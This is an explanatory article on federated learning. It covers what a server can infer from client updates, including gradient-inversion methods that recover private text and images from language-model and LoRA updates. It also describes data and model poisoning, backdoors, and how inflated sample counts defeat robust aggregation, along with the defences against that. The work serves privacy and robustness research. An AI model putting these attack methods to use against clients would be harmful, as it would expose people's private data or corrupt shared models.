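# What a Federated Learning Server Can and Cannot Infer from Client Updates

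## What does the server receive in a round of federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data from many parties without collecting that data. Each party, called a client, may be a phone, a hospital or a bank. It trains the model on its own data and sends a central server an update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it back to the clients. The name and the standard method come from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed leaving training data on people's mobile devices and collecting only the updates, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

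Federated learning is designed to keep the data away from the server, so the server also lacks what it would need to check a client's work. If a client trains on mislabelled examples, or skips the training and sends made-up numbers, the server has only the update and a few accompanying facts as evidence. How much it can conclude from them depends first on exactly what the client sends.

### Many devices or a few organisations

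Federations come in two main sizes, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls cross-device and cross-silo. A cross-device federation can draw on as many as ten billion phones or other small devices. The server cannot address a particular device by name, each device will probably take part only once in a given training task, and 5% or more of the participants are likely to drop out of any round. A cross-silo federation typically has between 2 and 100 clients, each an organisation that the server can identify by name and that can take part in every round.

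Google's Gboard keyboard is the usual example of the first kind. Google tells users in an undated help page, *Learn how Gboard gets better*, that federated learning runs only while the phone is charging, on Wi-Fi and not in use, and that the phone sends what it has learned but not the text. Xu and Zhang (2025) reported in *Synthetic and federated* that every production Gboard language model trained on user data used federated learning with differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one person.

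Google has since begun to replace the older Gboard system, in which phones send updates, with one in which they send encrypted training data and no longer compute updates. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new production system. Only programs approved in advance can decrypt the data, and they run inside server processors that hide their memory from the machine's operator and can prove which program they are running. The only content the operator sees is the results those programs release. This reverses an earlier preference. A 2019 survey by Avent and colleagues, co-written by two of the new system's designers, Zachary Garrett and Daniel Ramage, had called sending raw examples to such hardware "strongly dispreferred", because a hardware failure would expose more than a failure that leaked updates.

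Hospital federations still follow the original pattern. The Cancer AI Alliance links four American cancer centres, whose combined data cover more than a million patients, according to Dana-Farber, one of the four. Fred Hutch (2026) describes a pilot in which another member is building a model to identify patients whose bone metastases need early radiation. Each participating centre trains the model on roughly 70% of its de-identified data and keeps the other 30% for testing. It then returns the model's parameters and some performance measures to a central location, which merges them.

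A client does not have to send a change to the whole model. The US National Cancer Institute is funding four centres this year to share LoRA adapters for MedGemma, a medical AI model, according to its *Federated Learning* page. An adapter is a small set of added parameters that a centre trains while leaving the large model unchanged, so the server receives only the adapter.

### One round, step by step

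Avent and colleagues break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks some clients from those currently eligible.
2. It sends them the current model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and produces an update.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them, dropping stragglers once enough clients have replied.
5. It applies the combined update to the shared model.

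Training repeats this process for between 500 and 10,000 rounds. In a cross-device federation, each round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices.

Many clients never reach step 3, so a server should not infer much from a missing update. Daly and colleagues report that when Google trained a Japanese language model on its older Gboard system, 35.5 million devices were available at some point over 38 days and 3,000 rounds, but only 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million received one but never finished it, for instance because somebody unplugged the phone.

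The combining in step 4 is usually a weighted average, and the weights follow from what the training is meant to achieve. Suppose client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, and let $F_k(w)$ be the average loss (a measure of error) on those examples when the model has parameters $w$. The goal is a model with a low average loss over everybody's examples together:

$$f(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}\, F_k(w)$$

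The fraction $n_k / \sum_j n_j$ is client $k$'s share of all the examples. It makes every example count equally, whichever client holds it.

The simpler of the two training schemes that McMahan and colleagues set out is FedSGD. Each client computes one gradient, $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, which points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest from the current model $w_t$. The server takes a step of size $\eta$, the learning rate, the opposite way:

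$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}\, g_k$$

If every client takes part, uses all its data and gives its true count, this sum is exactly the gradient that a data centre holding all the data would have computed. (Some versions have each client use only a random sample of its data, which makes the match approximate.)

FedSGD needs a great many rounds, and communication is the expensive part when the clients are phones. FedAvg, the second scheme, has each client do more work between messages. The client splits its data into batches of size $B$, takes a gradient step on each batch in turn, and goes through the whole dataset $E$ times, which comes to about $E n_k / B$ steps. It then returns the model it has ended up with, $w^k_{t+1}$, and the server averages the models:

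$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

The server knows the model it sent out, so it can subtract it from each returned model to get the client's update, $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$. Because the weights add up to 1, the formula is the same as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}\, \Delta_k$$

FedSGD is the special case in which each client takes a single step on all of its data, so $\Delta_k = -\eta g_k$.

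McMahan and colleagues trained a model to 99% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in 20 rounds with FedAvg, compared with 626 with FedSGD, when the images were shuffled and dealt out evenly among clients. In each FedAvg round, a participating client went through its 600 images five times in batches of ten, which took 300 steps. It then sent the server one list of about 1.7 million numbers, the model's parameters after step 300. The 299 intermediate models stayed on the client, so the server saw less of the training than it would have with FedSGD.

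The formulas don't specify where $n_k$ comes from. In an experiment, the researchers know it because they divided the data among the clients. In a real federation, the client has to supply it. In Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, the server reads each client's weight from an entry named "num-examples" in the metrics the client returned (Flower Labs, *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedavg*, 2025). Before averaging, the server confirms that the expected records have arrived. Whether it could also check the number is a separate problem. Some researchers avoid the question by giving every client the same weight, as *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does in its benchmark of attacks and defences.

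### A toy round

A round with three clients, A, B and C, and a model with only two parameters is small enough to work out by hand.

| Client | Update | Reported sample count | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 100 | 1/4 |
| B | (4, 3) | 100 | 1/4 |
| C | (−3, 4) | 200 | 1/2 |

The server's weighted average is

$$\tfrac14(3,4) + \tfrac14(4,3) + \tfrac12(-3,4) = (0.25,\ 3.75)$$

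All three updates increase the second parameter, so it goes up. A and B move the first parameter in one direction and C moves it in the other, and C's update, which has double weight, almost cancels theirs. If C had reported 100 examples, the same three updates would have averaged about (1.33, 3.67).

The server can also compute the norm of each update and the cosine similarity of any two. The norm is the update's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For A that is √(9 + 16) = 5, and B and C also have norm 5. The cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two updates, which equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A and B point in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. C is much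 less similar to either, at (−9 + 16)/25 = 0.28 with A and (−12 + 12)/25 = 0 with B.

### Four kinds of information

The server now has a fair amount in front of it, but the items do not all have the same standing.

| | What it includes | In the toy round |
|---|---|---|
| What the server receives | The update; incidentally, who sent it, when, and who took part in which rounds | (3, 4) from A, (4, 3) from B, (−3, 4) from C |
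| What it computes | Norms, cosine similarities, averages | Norms 5, 5, 5; cosines 0.96, 0.28, 0; average (0.25, 3.75) |
| What clients merely tell it | Sample counts, loss or accuracy on local data | Counts 100, 100, 200 |
| What it never sees | The examples, their labels, the training run | Whatever A, B and C did to arrive at their updates |

The first and third rows separate the update from the sample count, even though both arrive in the same message, because the update is the contribution itself and the count is a claim about something else. Whatever C did or failed to do, (−3, 4) is what C put into the average, and the server can use it without relying on any claim from C. The count of 200 describes a dataset held elsewhere and may be false.

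Reported losses and accuracies have the same weakness as the counts. Flower's default code averages the clients' metrics, using the reported counts as weights. Suppose A and B report 80% accuracy, and C reports 96% along with a count that gives it half the weight. The server computes an average of 88%, with C having supplied both the highest score and the count used to weight it.

The quantities in the second row are more reliable because the server computes them itself. However, it computes them from the updates, so a norm or a cosine can make a pattern in the updates easier to see but cannot add information about the clients that the updates didn't already contain.

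The incidental details in the first row are easy to overlook because averaging does not use them. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that the server does not need to know an update's source, so clients could send their updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. Flower's server receives a node number with every reply, but its averaging code ignores the number and uses only the contents. A server must keep the number to detect repeated misbehaviour by the same client.

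Timing can also reveal information about the data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of speakers of American and British English, whose phones will tend to be plugged in at different hours, so the time of a reply hints at the kind of text the phone trained on. In Google's new system, the operator cannot read the uploads but can still observe which of them each round of training uses. Other systems withhold part of what the first row lists by masking the updates, so that the server can recover only their sum.

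The last row is a partial exception. The server wrote, or at least sent out, the training program, so it has the number of passes, batch size and learning rate each client was supposed to use, but it does not observe the training itself.

### Honest differences and bad contributions

C's update could look odd even if C is honest, because honest clients hold different data and so send different updates. This variation is usually called heterogeneity. When each client's data amount to a random draw from the same pool, the data are called IID (independent and identically distributed), and each client's loss equals, on average, the loss over all clients' data. When data are not IID, McMahan and colleagues write, one client's loss can be an "arbitrarily bad approximation" to the overall loss.

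They tested an extreme case of uneven data by sorting the MNIST images by digit and giving each of 100 clients two blocks of them, so that most clients saw only two of the ten digits. With the same FedAvg settings as before, reaching 99% accuracy took 229 rounds instead of 20. Uneven data do not always slow training, though. They also trained a model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client. This naturally uneven split reached the target accuracy in 41 rounds, compared with 192 for an evenly mixed version. They guessed that this was because a few roles had a great many lines, which made long local training worthwhile.

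Other updates are odd because of poisoning. In data poisoning, someone corrupts a client's training data, for instance by swapping labels, and the client then runs the prescribed training on it. In model poisoning, the client submits an update that the prescribed training did not produce. It may have trained with a different learning rate or loss function, altered the result afterwards, or not trained at all. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) regard the model poisoner as much stronger, since a data poisoner can influence the update only through the data.

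A Byzantine client is one that may send anything to the server, through malice or malfunction. The term comes from research on distributed computing, where it covers both saboteurs and machines with failing disks. A server that receives a garbled update often cannot tell whether the client is malicious or faulty. Usage varies, and Zhang and colleagues apply the word to attacks that try to stop the shared model from learning at all.

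A backdoor is defined by the attacker's goal, which is to make the model work normally except on inputs that carry a chosen mark. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a particular sticker on it. Both data poisoning and model poisoning can produce a backdoor. Testing the model on ordinary inputs may not reveal it, because the attacker wants the model to do well on those.

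Client C could be a hospital with an unusual mix of patients, a hospital where somebody switched the labels on half the scans, or a machine that did no training and sent two numbers an attacker chose. If each submits (−3, 4) and reports 200 examples, the server's table has the same entries in all three cases: a norm of 5, cosines of 0.28 and 0 with the other updates, and half the weight in the average. Most of the published defences that Khan and colleagues classify run on the server before averaging and judge each update by measures like these.

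## What does an update reveal about a client's data?

Norms and cosine similarities summarize an update in a few numbers, but the server holds the whole update, which can have millions of entries. The client calculated those entries from its examples, and a server that knows the model can sometimes reconstruct the examples from them. Researchers call this gradient inversion. They usually assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it receives.

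### How a gradient encodes an example

The easiest place to see the problem is a linear layer, a component of almost every neural network. It turns an input $x$ into an output $y = Wx + b$, where the weights $W$ and the bias $b$ are the layer's parameters. Take a layer with two inputs and one output, so that $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. Raising $w_1$ by a tiny amount raises $y$ by $x_1$ times that amount, while raising $b$ raises $y$ one for one. The loss $L$ responds to any change in $y$ at the rate $dL/dy$, so the gradients are

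$$\frac{dL}{dW} = \frac{dL}{dy}\,x, \qquad \frac{dL}{db} = \frac{dL}{dy}$$

The server doesn't know $dL/dy$ in advance, but the second gradient supplies it. Dividing the first by the second returns $x$.

Suppose a client has one example, $x = (2, 5)$, and $dL/dy = 0.3$. Its weight gradient is (0.6, 1.5) and its bias gradient is 0.3. The server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets (2, 5). If the client instead sends a FedSGD update with a learning rate of 0.1, the entries become −0.06, −0.15 and −0.03, but their ratios are the same, so the server still gets (2, 5). If the layer is the network's first and the input is an image, $x$ contains the pixel values.

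A batch of two mixes the examples. If the second example is (4, 1) with $dL/dy = 0.1$, its gradients are (0.4, 0.1) for the weights and 0.1 for the bias. The client averages these with the first example's gradients and gets (0.5, 0.8) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives (2.5, 4), which is three parts (2, 5) to one part (4, 1), because the first example's $dL/dy$ was three times the second's. If the second example's $dL/dy$ had been −0.1, the result would have been (1, 7), which does not lie between the two examples.

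Real layers have many outputs, or neurons, each with its own weights and bias, which lets the server undo some of the mixing between examples. With ReLU, a common activation function, a neuron switches off for any example that gives it a negative value, so that example adds nothing to the neuron's gradient. If only one example in the batch switches a neuron on, the server can recover that example exactly by dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient.

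*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses each recovered example to recover the next. The server runs the example through the model, calculates its contribution to every other neuron's gradient and subtracts it. In the toy batch, (2, 5) contributed (0.3, 0.75) to the average for the weights and 0.15 to the average for the bias. Subtracting these leaves (0.2, 0.05) and 0.05, and dividing the first by the second gives (4, 1).

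One attack recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, along with their labels, from a single FedSGD gradient on an honestly trained network. According to the paper that introduced it, the best earlier method for a server that only observes, *SPEAR++* (2025), recovered at most about 65 images on a network of the same width. The new attack requires a first layer that is fully connected (every input feeds every neuron) and uses ReLU, so these percentages do not apply to image models without such a layer.

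### Searching for data that match

Where division fails, the server can search. It knows the model, so it can compute the gradient that any candidate data would have produced, and look for candidates whose gradient comes close to the observed gradient $g$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \left\| \nabla_w L(x; w) - g \right\|^2$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's parameters, which stay fixed while the server varies the data. The server starts from random noise or a rough guess, computes the gradient of that guess, measures its distance to $g$, and adjusts the guess to shrink that distance. It repeats these steps until the match is good enough or it abandons the search.

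Most of the early work used images. The survey chapter *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attack that worked on batches of up to eight images and a later one that showed some recovery was feasible from a batch of 100. It also reports that gradients from early training rounds reveal more than those from later ones. Uneven data can also help the server. When a batch contains only one or two classes, as often happens on a phone, an attack could reconstruct entire batches of 16 faces or digits.

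A search is not guaranteed to find the right input, because quite different inputs can have nearly the same gradient. Attackers therefore add a prior, meaning some knowledge of what real data look like. This may be a generator trained on similar pictures for images, or a language model that assigns higher probability to fluent sentences for text.

### Why language models leak words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table called the input embedding. The table has one row of numbers per token in the vocabulary. A batch uses only the rows for the tokens it contains, so the gradient for every other row is exactly zero. The server can therefore list the tokens in the batch by checking which rows have a nonzero gradient.

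*Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used this as the first step of an attack. For one small batch, the list included "cat", "chases", "dogs", "mouse" and "sleeping". The list doesn't show word order or how often each word appears. Some models have a second table, with a row for each position in a sentence, and its non-zero rows gave the length of the longest sentence in the batch.

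If the client uses plain gradient descent, taking several local steps does not hide the words, because the row of a token that never appears does not change. The words are harder to identify in models that use one table for both reading and predicting words, because every prediction assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, which gives every row some gradient. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, handle these models by taking the rows with the largest gradients and estimating which of them served as input. They expect this to find most of the words that were present but also to include some that were not.

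If a client freezes the embedding table and sends no gradient for it, the server can still use the next layer's gradient, because the linear-layer formula applies there too. Each token enters that layer as a vector, and the weight gradient is the sum of every token's vector multiplied by its own $dL/dy$. Each column of the gradient is therefore a linear combination of the input vectors. If the batch has fewer tokens than a vector has entries, these combinations span only part of the space of possible vectors, and the server can check which tokens in the vocabulary have vectors in that part.

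*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) applies a vocabulary check of this kind to updates that contain only adapters. The check is possible because the server can use the frozen embedding table to determine exactly which vector the adapter would have received for each word.

### Text recovered in 2026

A server that knows which words are in a client's data must still reconstruct the sentences. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) first shortlists likely tokens, then assembles them into fluent candidate sentences, and finally picks the few candidates whose combined gradients best match the observed gradient.

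Most of their tests used a single gradient, but one set used FedAvg, in which the client takes many local steps. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on film reviews. By default, the client made ten passes over its data with a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of four, and they varied one of these settings at a time. They scored the recovered text with ROUGE-1, which measures how much its words overlap with those of the original, with 100 as a perfect score.

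| Setting varied | Values | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 2, 5, 10, 20 | 99.1, 97.5, 95.3, 95.7 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001, 0.00005, 0.0001 | 99.8, 98.7, 94.5 |
| Batch size within local training | 2, 8, 16 | 93.3, 97.7, 99.5 |

Scores for matching pairs of adjacent words were nearly as high, between 91.4 and 99.1, so the method recovered much of the word order too. The standard setting appears twice, with scores of 95.3 and 94.5, so gaps of about a point probably mean little. Overall, recovery gets slightly worse the further the model moves during local training, whether through more passes, a higher learning rate or smaller batches (which mean more steps). Even after 20 passes, the score was above 95. Li and Li do not say how many reviews each client held in this experiment, though. That number matters because in their single-gradient tests with longer film reviews and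 a larger model, GPT-J, ROUGE-1 fell from 99.5 for one review to 88.4 for a batch of eight.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, with one gradient per attack and ten batches per setting. Its method gradually adjusts candidate vectors to fit the part of the space that the gradient picks out, across 15 layers of the model, and then replaces each vector with the nearest real token. This avoids checking vocabulary items one by one. On Gemma-3-4B, with 16-token passages, the method scored 98.8 on ROUGE-1 for a single passage and 92.2 for a batch of eight.

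Recovery was harder on EmbeddingGemma, which turns a text into a vector for tasks such as search. Scores fell from 90.8 for one passage to 60.3 for a batch of 16. Gemma-3-4B processes text from left to right, so what it computes at each position depends only on the text up to that point, and the server can recover one token at a time. In EmbeddingGemma, every position depends on every other, so the server has to solve for the whole text at once. The server often recovered the right words in the wrong order. For one passage of 256 tokens, ROUGE-1 was 64.5, but ROUGE-L, a related score that depends on word order, was 26.5.

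Kalikman and colleagues assume that the server knows the batch size and the length of every passage. A server operator who wrote the training program would know the batch size but not necessarily the passage lengths. Their method also requires a batch to have fewer tokens than a vector has entries. If the batch has more, the mixtures fill the whole space and every word in the vocabulary passes the test.

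### Images recovered from low-rank adapters

Many federations now train only part of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds pairs of thin matrices to the model and trains little else, so the server receives far fewer numbers. The US National Cancer Institute's centres are sharing adapters of this kind for MedGemma.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna et al., 2026) tested how much LoRA protects images, using a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. With LoRA, the server gets little information about where each patch belongs, so its reconstructions often come out jumbled. The researchers therefore had the server send out a slightly modified model with trainable position markers in every layer. The gradients of those markers help put the patches back in place.

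In the one-step test, each client computed a gradient on a single small image from CIFAR-10, a standard photograph dataset. The attack used a generator trained on similar images, and the researchers measured reconstruction quality by PSNR, a scale in decibels on which a gain of 10 means a tenth of the squared pixel error. The attack reached 15.77 dB without the added markers and 25.91 dB with them. Shrinking the adapter to rank 16, an eighth of the usual size, did not remove the risk, since the markers still improved the result by 10.67 dB.

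The attack did much worse when clients took several local steps. Each client held 16 images and took between two and eight steps, and PSNR was between 13.12 and 13.58 with the markers and about 11 without them. Even with the markers, PSNR was lower than the unaided attack achieved on a single image, and the squared error was at least 17 times that of the best one-step result. The number of images may matter more than the number of steps, since the server had to separate 16 images instead of one, and going from two steps to eight made no real difference.

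Badiya and colleagues class their server as honest-but-curious because it announces the model's design before training and does not interfere with the clients' local training. But a server that chooses a design for what its gradients reveal has more power than one that only reads updates from a standard model. The 15.77 dB figure is more relevant to the second kind of server.

### Labels, membership and group properties

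A server that cannot rebuild the examples may still learn something about them. Labels are the easiest target. In a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, each class $k$ has its own bias in the final layer. For one example, the gradient of that bias is the probability the model gave to class $k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the true label. Averaged over a batch, this becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = \bar{p}_k - q_k$$

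where $\bar{p}_k$ is the average probability the model gave to class $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of examples with that label. A new model with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1. If the gradient for the digit 3 is −0.4, about half the client's examples are 3s.

Later in training, $\bar{p}_k$ depends on the client's data, and the server has to estimate it. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), an attacker uses public data to estimate the typical gradient for each class, then finds the mix of classes that best explains the update. The attack recovered seven of eight labels from a single client, but did worse than assuming that all classes were equally common once the server saw only the combined update of more than five clients. *Fed-Listing* (2026) describes a version for models that work on networks of linked items. The server divides its own dataset among simulated clients, some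 of which lack certain classes or have only one, and records their final-layer gradients to compare with a real client's. The approach needs data that resemble the clients' own, which a server may not have. *Whispers of Data* (2025) also proposes simulating clients, but first estimates how much data the target client has.

In membership inference, the server already has a particular record, such as one patient's file, and tries to determine whether it was in the client's data. The linear-layer formula suggests a test. If a client trained on (2, 5) alone, every row of its weight gradient is a multiple of (2, 5), so the server can rule out (4, 1) as the example. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) develops this idea into an attack by an honest-but-curious server, which measures how much of a record's internal vector falls outside the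 space that the gradient spans. Such attacks are harder on federated language models because clients often train only a few parameters, and because the gradients of different texts are so alike that one text's contribution is difficult to pick out. According to *FISGuard* (2026), a defence against the attack, the attack may work on any trainable linear layer that takes in private data directly and whose gradients the server can see.

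The closest measurement of attack success on adapters comes from outside federated learning. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) ran 15 attacks on language models fine-tuned with LoRA and reached an AUC of 0.775. Given one record from the training data and one from outside it, an attack with that AUC would score the training record higher 77.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Some of the attacks compare the fine-tuned model with the original, which a federated server could also do for each client. The figure is only a rough guide, because a single round of local training may leave fainter traces than a full training run.

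Property inference is the attempt to learn facts about a dataset as a whole, such as whether most of a hospital's patients are elderly. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) cites earlier work by Melis and colleagues showing that updates can reveal properties unrelated to the model's task. These properties can be personal, because a client's data may all concern one person, as *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out. If a phone trains on its owner's health measurements, for example, a property of the dataset is a fact about the owner.

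*FedMeNF* (2025) sets up a test of this kind with clients who each have pictures of their own car. The server uses a client's local model to generate an image of the car, and a classifier then guesses whether it is a saloon, an SUV or a coupe. The server does not need to recover any of the original photographs. *IntraShuffler* (2026) describes how a server could infer coarse properties of a client's data even from updates with added noise, and link that client's updates across rounds, because a client with unusual data tends to push the model in a similar direction each time.

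### What makes recovery harder

Large batches are the most consistent obstacle, since every extra example adds to the mixture. The effect of local steps varies more. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* that gradient inversion has inherent limits under practical local training and poses only a limited threat to real systems. Li and Li's results weaken that conclusion for text, where 10 or 20 passes over the data barely protected the client. They do not overturn it for a hospital that trains on thousands of scans, because the 2026 experiments tested nothing close to that.

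Sending only part of the update also helps, but unreliably, because the benefit depends on which part is sent. A LoRA update may omit the positions of image patches and still contain enough to identify words. Rounding had a small effect on the newest method. When Kalikman and colleagues stored gradients at half the usual precision, their score on Gemma-3-4B dropped from 99.1 to 94.5. Adding noise, or letting the server see only the sum of many updates, can help much more.

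Many published tests favour the attacker. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) acknowledges that nearly all its experiments use one example, one local step and known labels, on targets chosen because they were vulnerable. Its results are therefore an upper bound on typical leakage, not an estimate of it. The same caution applies to the one-image test on vision transformers. A phone that trains on a few short messages comes much closer to these conditions than a hospital does.

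A client can also change its data before training. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing each token with one that has a similar embedding but a different meaning, chosen to leave the model's internal calculations nearly unchanged. A server that inverted such an update perfectly would obtain the substitute text. The strongest attacks recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens, and the trained models performed about as well as they did without the substitution.

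Every inference in this section assumes that the client computed its update as prescribed, on the data the server wants to know about. In the toy example, a client with no data could send 0.6, 1.5 and 0.3, and the server's division would still give the data point (2, 5).

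## Can the server check how many examples a client used?

In the toy round, C reported 200 examples and got half the weight. If C reports 1,800 instead, the total becomes 2,000, C's weight rises to 0.9, and A and B are left with 0.05 each:

$$0.05\,(3,4) + 0.05\,(4,3) + 0.9\,(-3,4) = (-2.35,\ 3.95)$$

The average was previously (0.25, 3.75), so the first parameter now moves in the opposite direction and more than nine times as far. No client changed its update, so all three norms are still 5 and the cosines are still 0.96, 0.28 and 0. A server that checks only those measures cannot detect the change.

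A client can have a financial reason to exaggerate its example count, because some proposed schemes pay clients according to how much data they report. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a self-interested client under such a scheme does best to report a good result and skip the work of training.

A false count can look normal. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested clients that trained normally on only 100 images but claimed 2,500. Every other client also reported 2,500, so comparing the counts would not have exposed the false ones. When 8 of the 20 clients overstated their counts this way, accuracy fell by 20%, even though the server used defences that discard outlying updates. Swapping labels or reversing updates reduced accuracy by only 2–5%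 against the same defences.

### Why the update need not expose the lie

Suppose a client has $n$ examples and puts $k$ copies of each into its training file. Write $\nabla \ell_i(w)$ for the gradient of the loss on example $i$. The average gradient over the enlarged file is

$$\frac{1}{kn}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\,\nabla \ell_i(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \ell_i(w)$$

The $k$ cancels. If C takes one step on all its data at once, as in FedSGD, 200 examples produce exactly the same update as a file of 1,800 rows containing nine copies of each, so no test on the update can tell them apart. Even perfect gradient inversion would give the server only the distinct examples and their proportions.

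Under FedAvg, the server has more evidence of how many examples a client used, because a client with more data takes more local steps. With batches of ten and five passes over the data, a client takes 100 steps on 200 examples and 900 on 1,800. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass took from 7 to 165 steps in one experiment, depending on how much data the client held. More steps often move the model further, so a very small update from a client that claims a lot of data might look suspicious.

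That inference assumes the client used the prescribed batch size, number of passes and learning rate. A client with 200 examples also takes 900 steps if it makes 45 passes instead of five. If its file contains nine copies of each example, it takes 900 steps even when it follows the prescribed program exactly.

When the training recipe is fixed, the size of the dataset can be inferred from the trained weights. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an image generator on sets of 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 images and trained a classifier to identify the size from the resulting adapter. The classifier was right 86% of the time, but only 60% when the fine-tuning included horizontal flips of the images, a routine way to stretch a small dataset. They also found that larger datasets were associated with smaller weight changes, which they attribute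 to faster overfitting on small sets. They held the number of training steps constant, whereas FedAvg holds the number of passes over the data constant, so the number of steps grows with the dataset. A server that didn't know which of these a client had done could take a large update as a sign of either more data or less.

Some servers correct for unequal training by dividing each update by the client's number of steps, then multiplying the combined update by the weighted average number of steps. *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026) describes this correction, which keeps clients from gaining extra influence by training longer. But if the server calculates the number of steps from the reported example count, a false count can still distort the result. In the toy round, the correction would give all three updates equal weight whatever C claimed, but C's false count would make the combined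 update about 2.2 times as large.

### Capping the counts

A server that can't verify clients' example counts can limit their influence. *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) proposes truncating the counts. The server assumes that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of clients are malicious and chooses the share of the total weight, $\alpha^*$, that those clients may hold without defeating its aggregation rule. It then reduces every count above a cap $U$ to $U$, using the largest $U$ for which the $\alpha$ fraction of clients with the largest counts hold at most $\alpha^*$ of the total weight after truncation.

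In the toy round, suppose one of the three clients is malicious and may hold at most half the weight. The reported counts are 100, 100 and 1,800. The cap $U$ has to satisfy $U/(200+U) \le 1/2$, so the largest allowed $U$ is 200, which returns C's weight to 0.5. The cap matches C's true count only by coincidence. The server would also cut the count to 200 if C really had 1,800 examples, and it would accept a claim of 200 if C had only 50.

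Portnoy and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays and on MNIST, assuming that 10% of clients were malicious and allowing them at most 50% of the total weight. In one test, an attacker claimed ten million examples. The MNIST training set has only 60,000, so that client held over 99% of the weight. The server's robust aggregation rules, which are meant to limit the effect of a minority of bad updates, also failed. One of these rules takes the weighted median of each parameter, and a client with more than half the weight determines that median.

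Truncation combined with the median or a trimmed mean (which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging) kept training stable when 10% of clients were malicious and each claimed a million examples. Without an attack, these combinations performed about as well as using the true counts. With a plain average, though, truncation sometimes did slightly worse under attack than ignoring counts, since it still let the attackers hold up to half the weight. Truncation also doesn't protect against the clients in Shi and colleagues' experiment, because a cap doesn't change relative weights when every client reports 2,500.

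### Judging the count and the update together

FedRA, which Yi, Wu and colleagues (2022) propose in *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning*, uses the count as a reason for closer scrutiny. If honest clients draw their data from the same pool, a larger dataset gives a less noisy gradient, so two clients with a lot of data should send similar updates. A client that claims a large count therefore has to be closer to the others. The server gives client $i$ the score

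$$s_i = n_i^{\gamma} \sum_j \sqrt{\frac{n_i n_j}{n_i+n_j}}\;\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert_1$$

where the last factor adds up the absolute differences between two updates, entry by entry. The sum runs over the updates nearest to $i$ by this count-adjusted distance, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily a large count adds to suspicion. The server discards the clients with the highest scores and averages the rest by their reported counts.

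The toy round is too small for the full rule, but it shows how strongly a lie affects the score. The distance between A and C is 6. The square root is about 8.2 when C reports 200 examples and 9.7 when it reports 1,800, and it can't exceed 10 however many examples C claims. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the first factor also grows by about a quarter, so the ninefold exaggeration raises C's score by about half in total.

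The server also has to decide how many clients to discard. FedRA treats the scores as a mixture of two bell curves, a low one for honest clients and a high one for malicious ones, and picks the most likely split. Yi and colleagues told the server how many clients in the whole federation were malicious (10%), but not how many would appear in each round.

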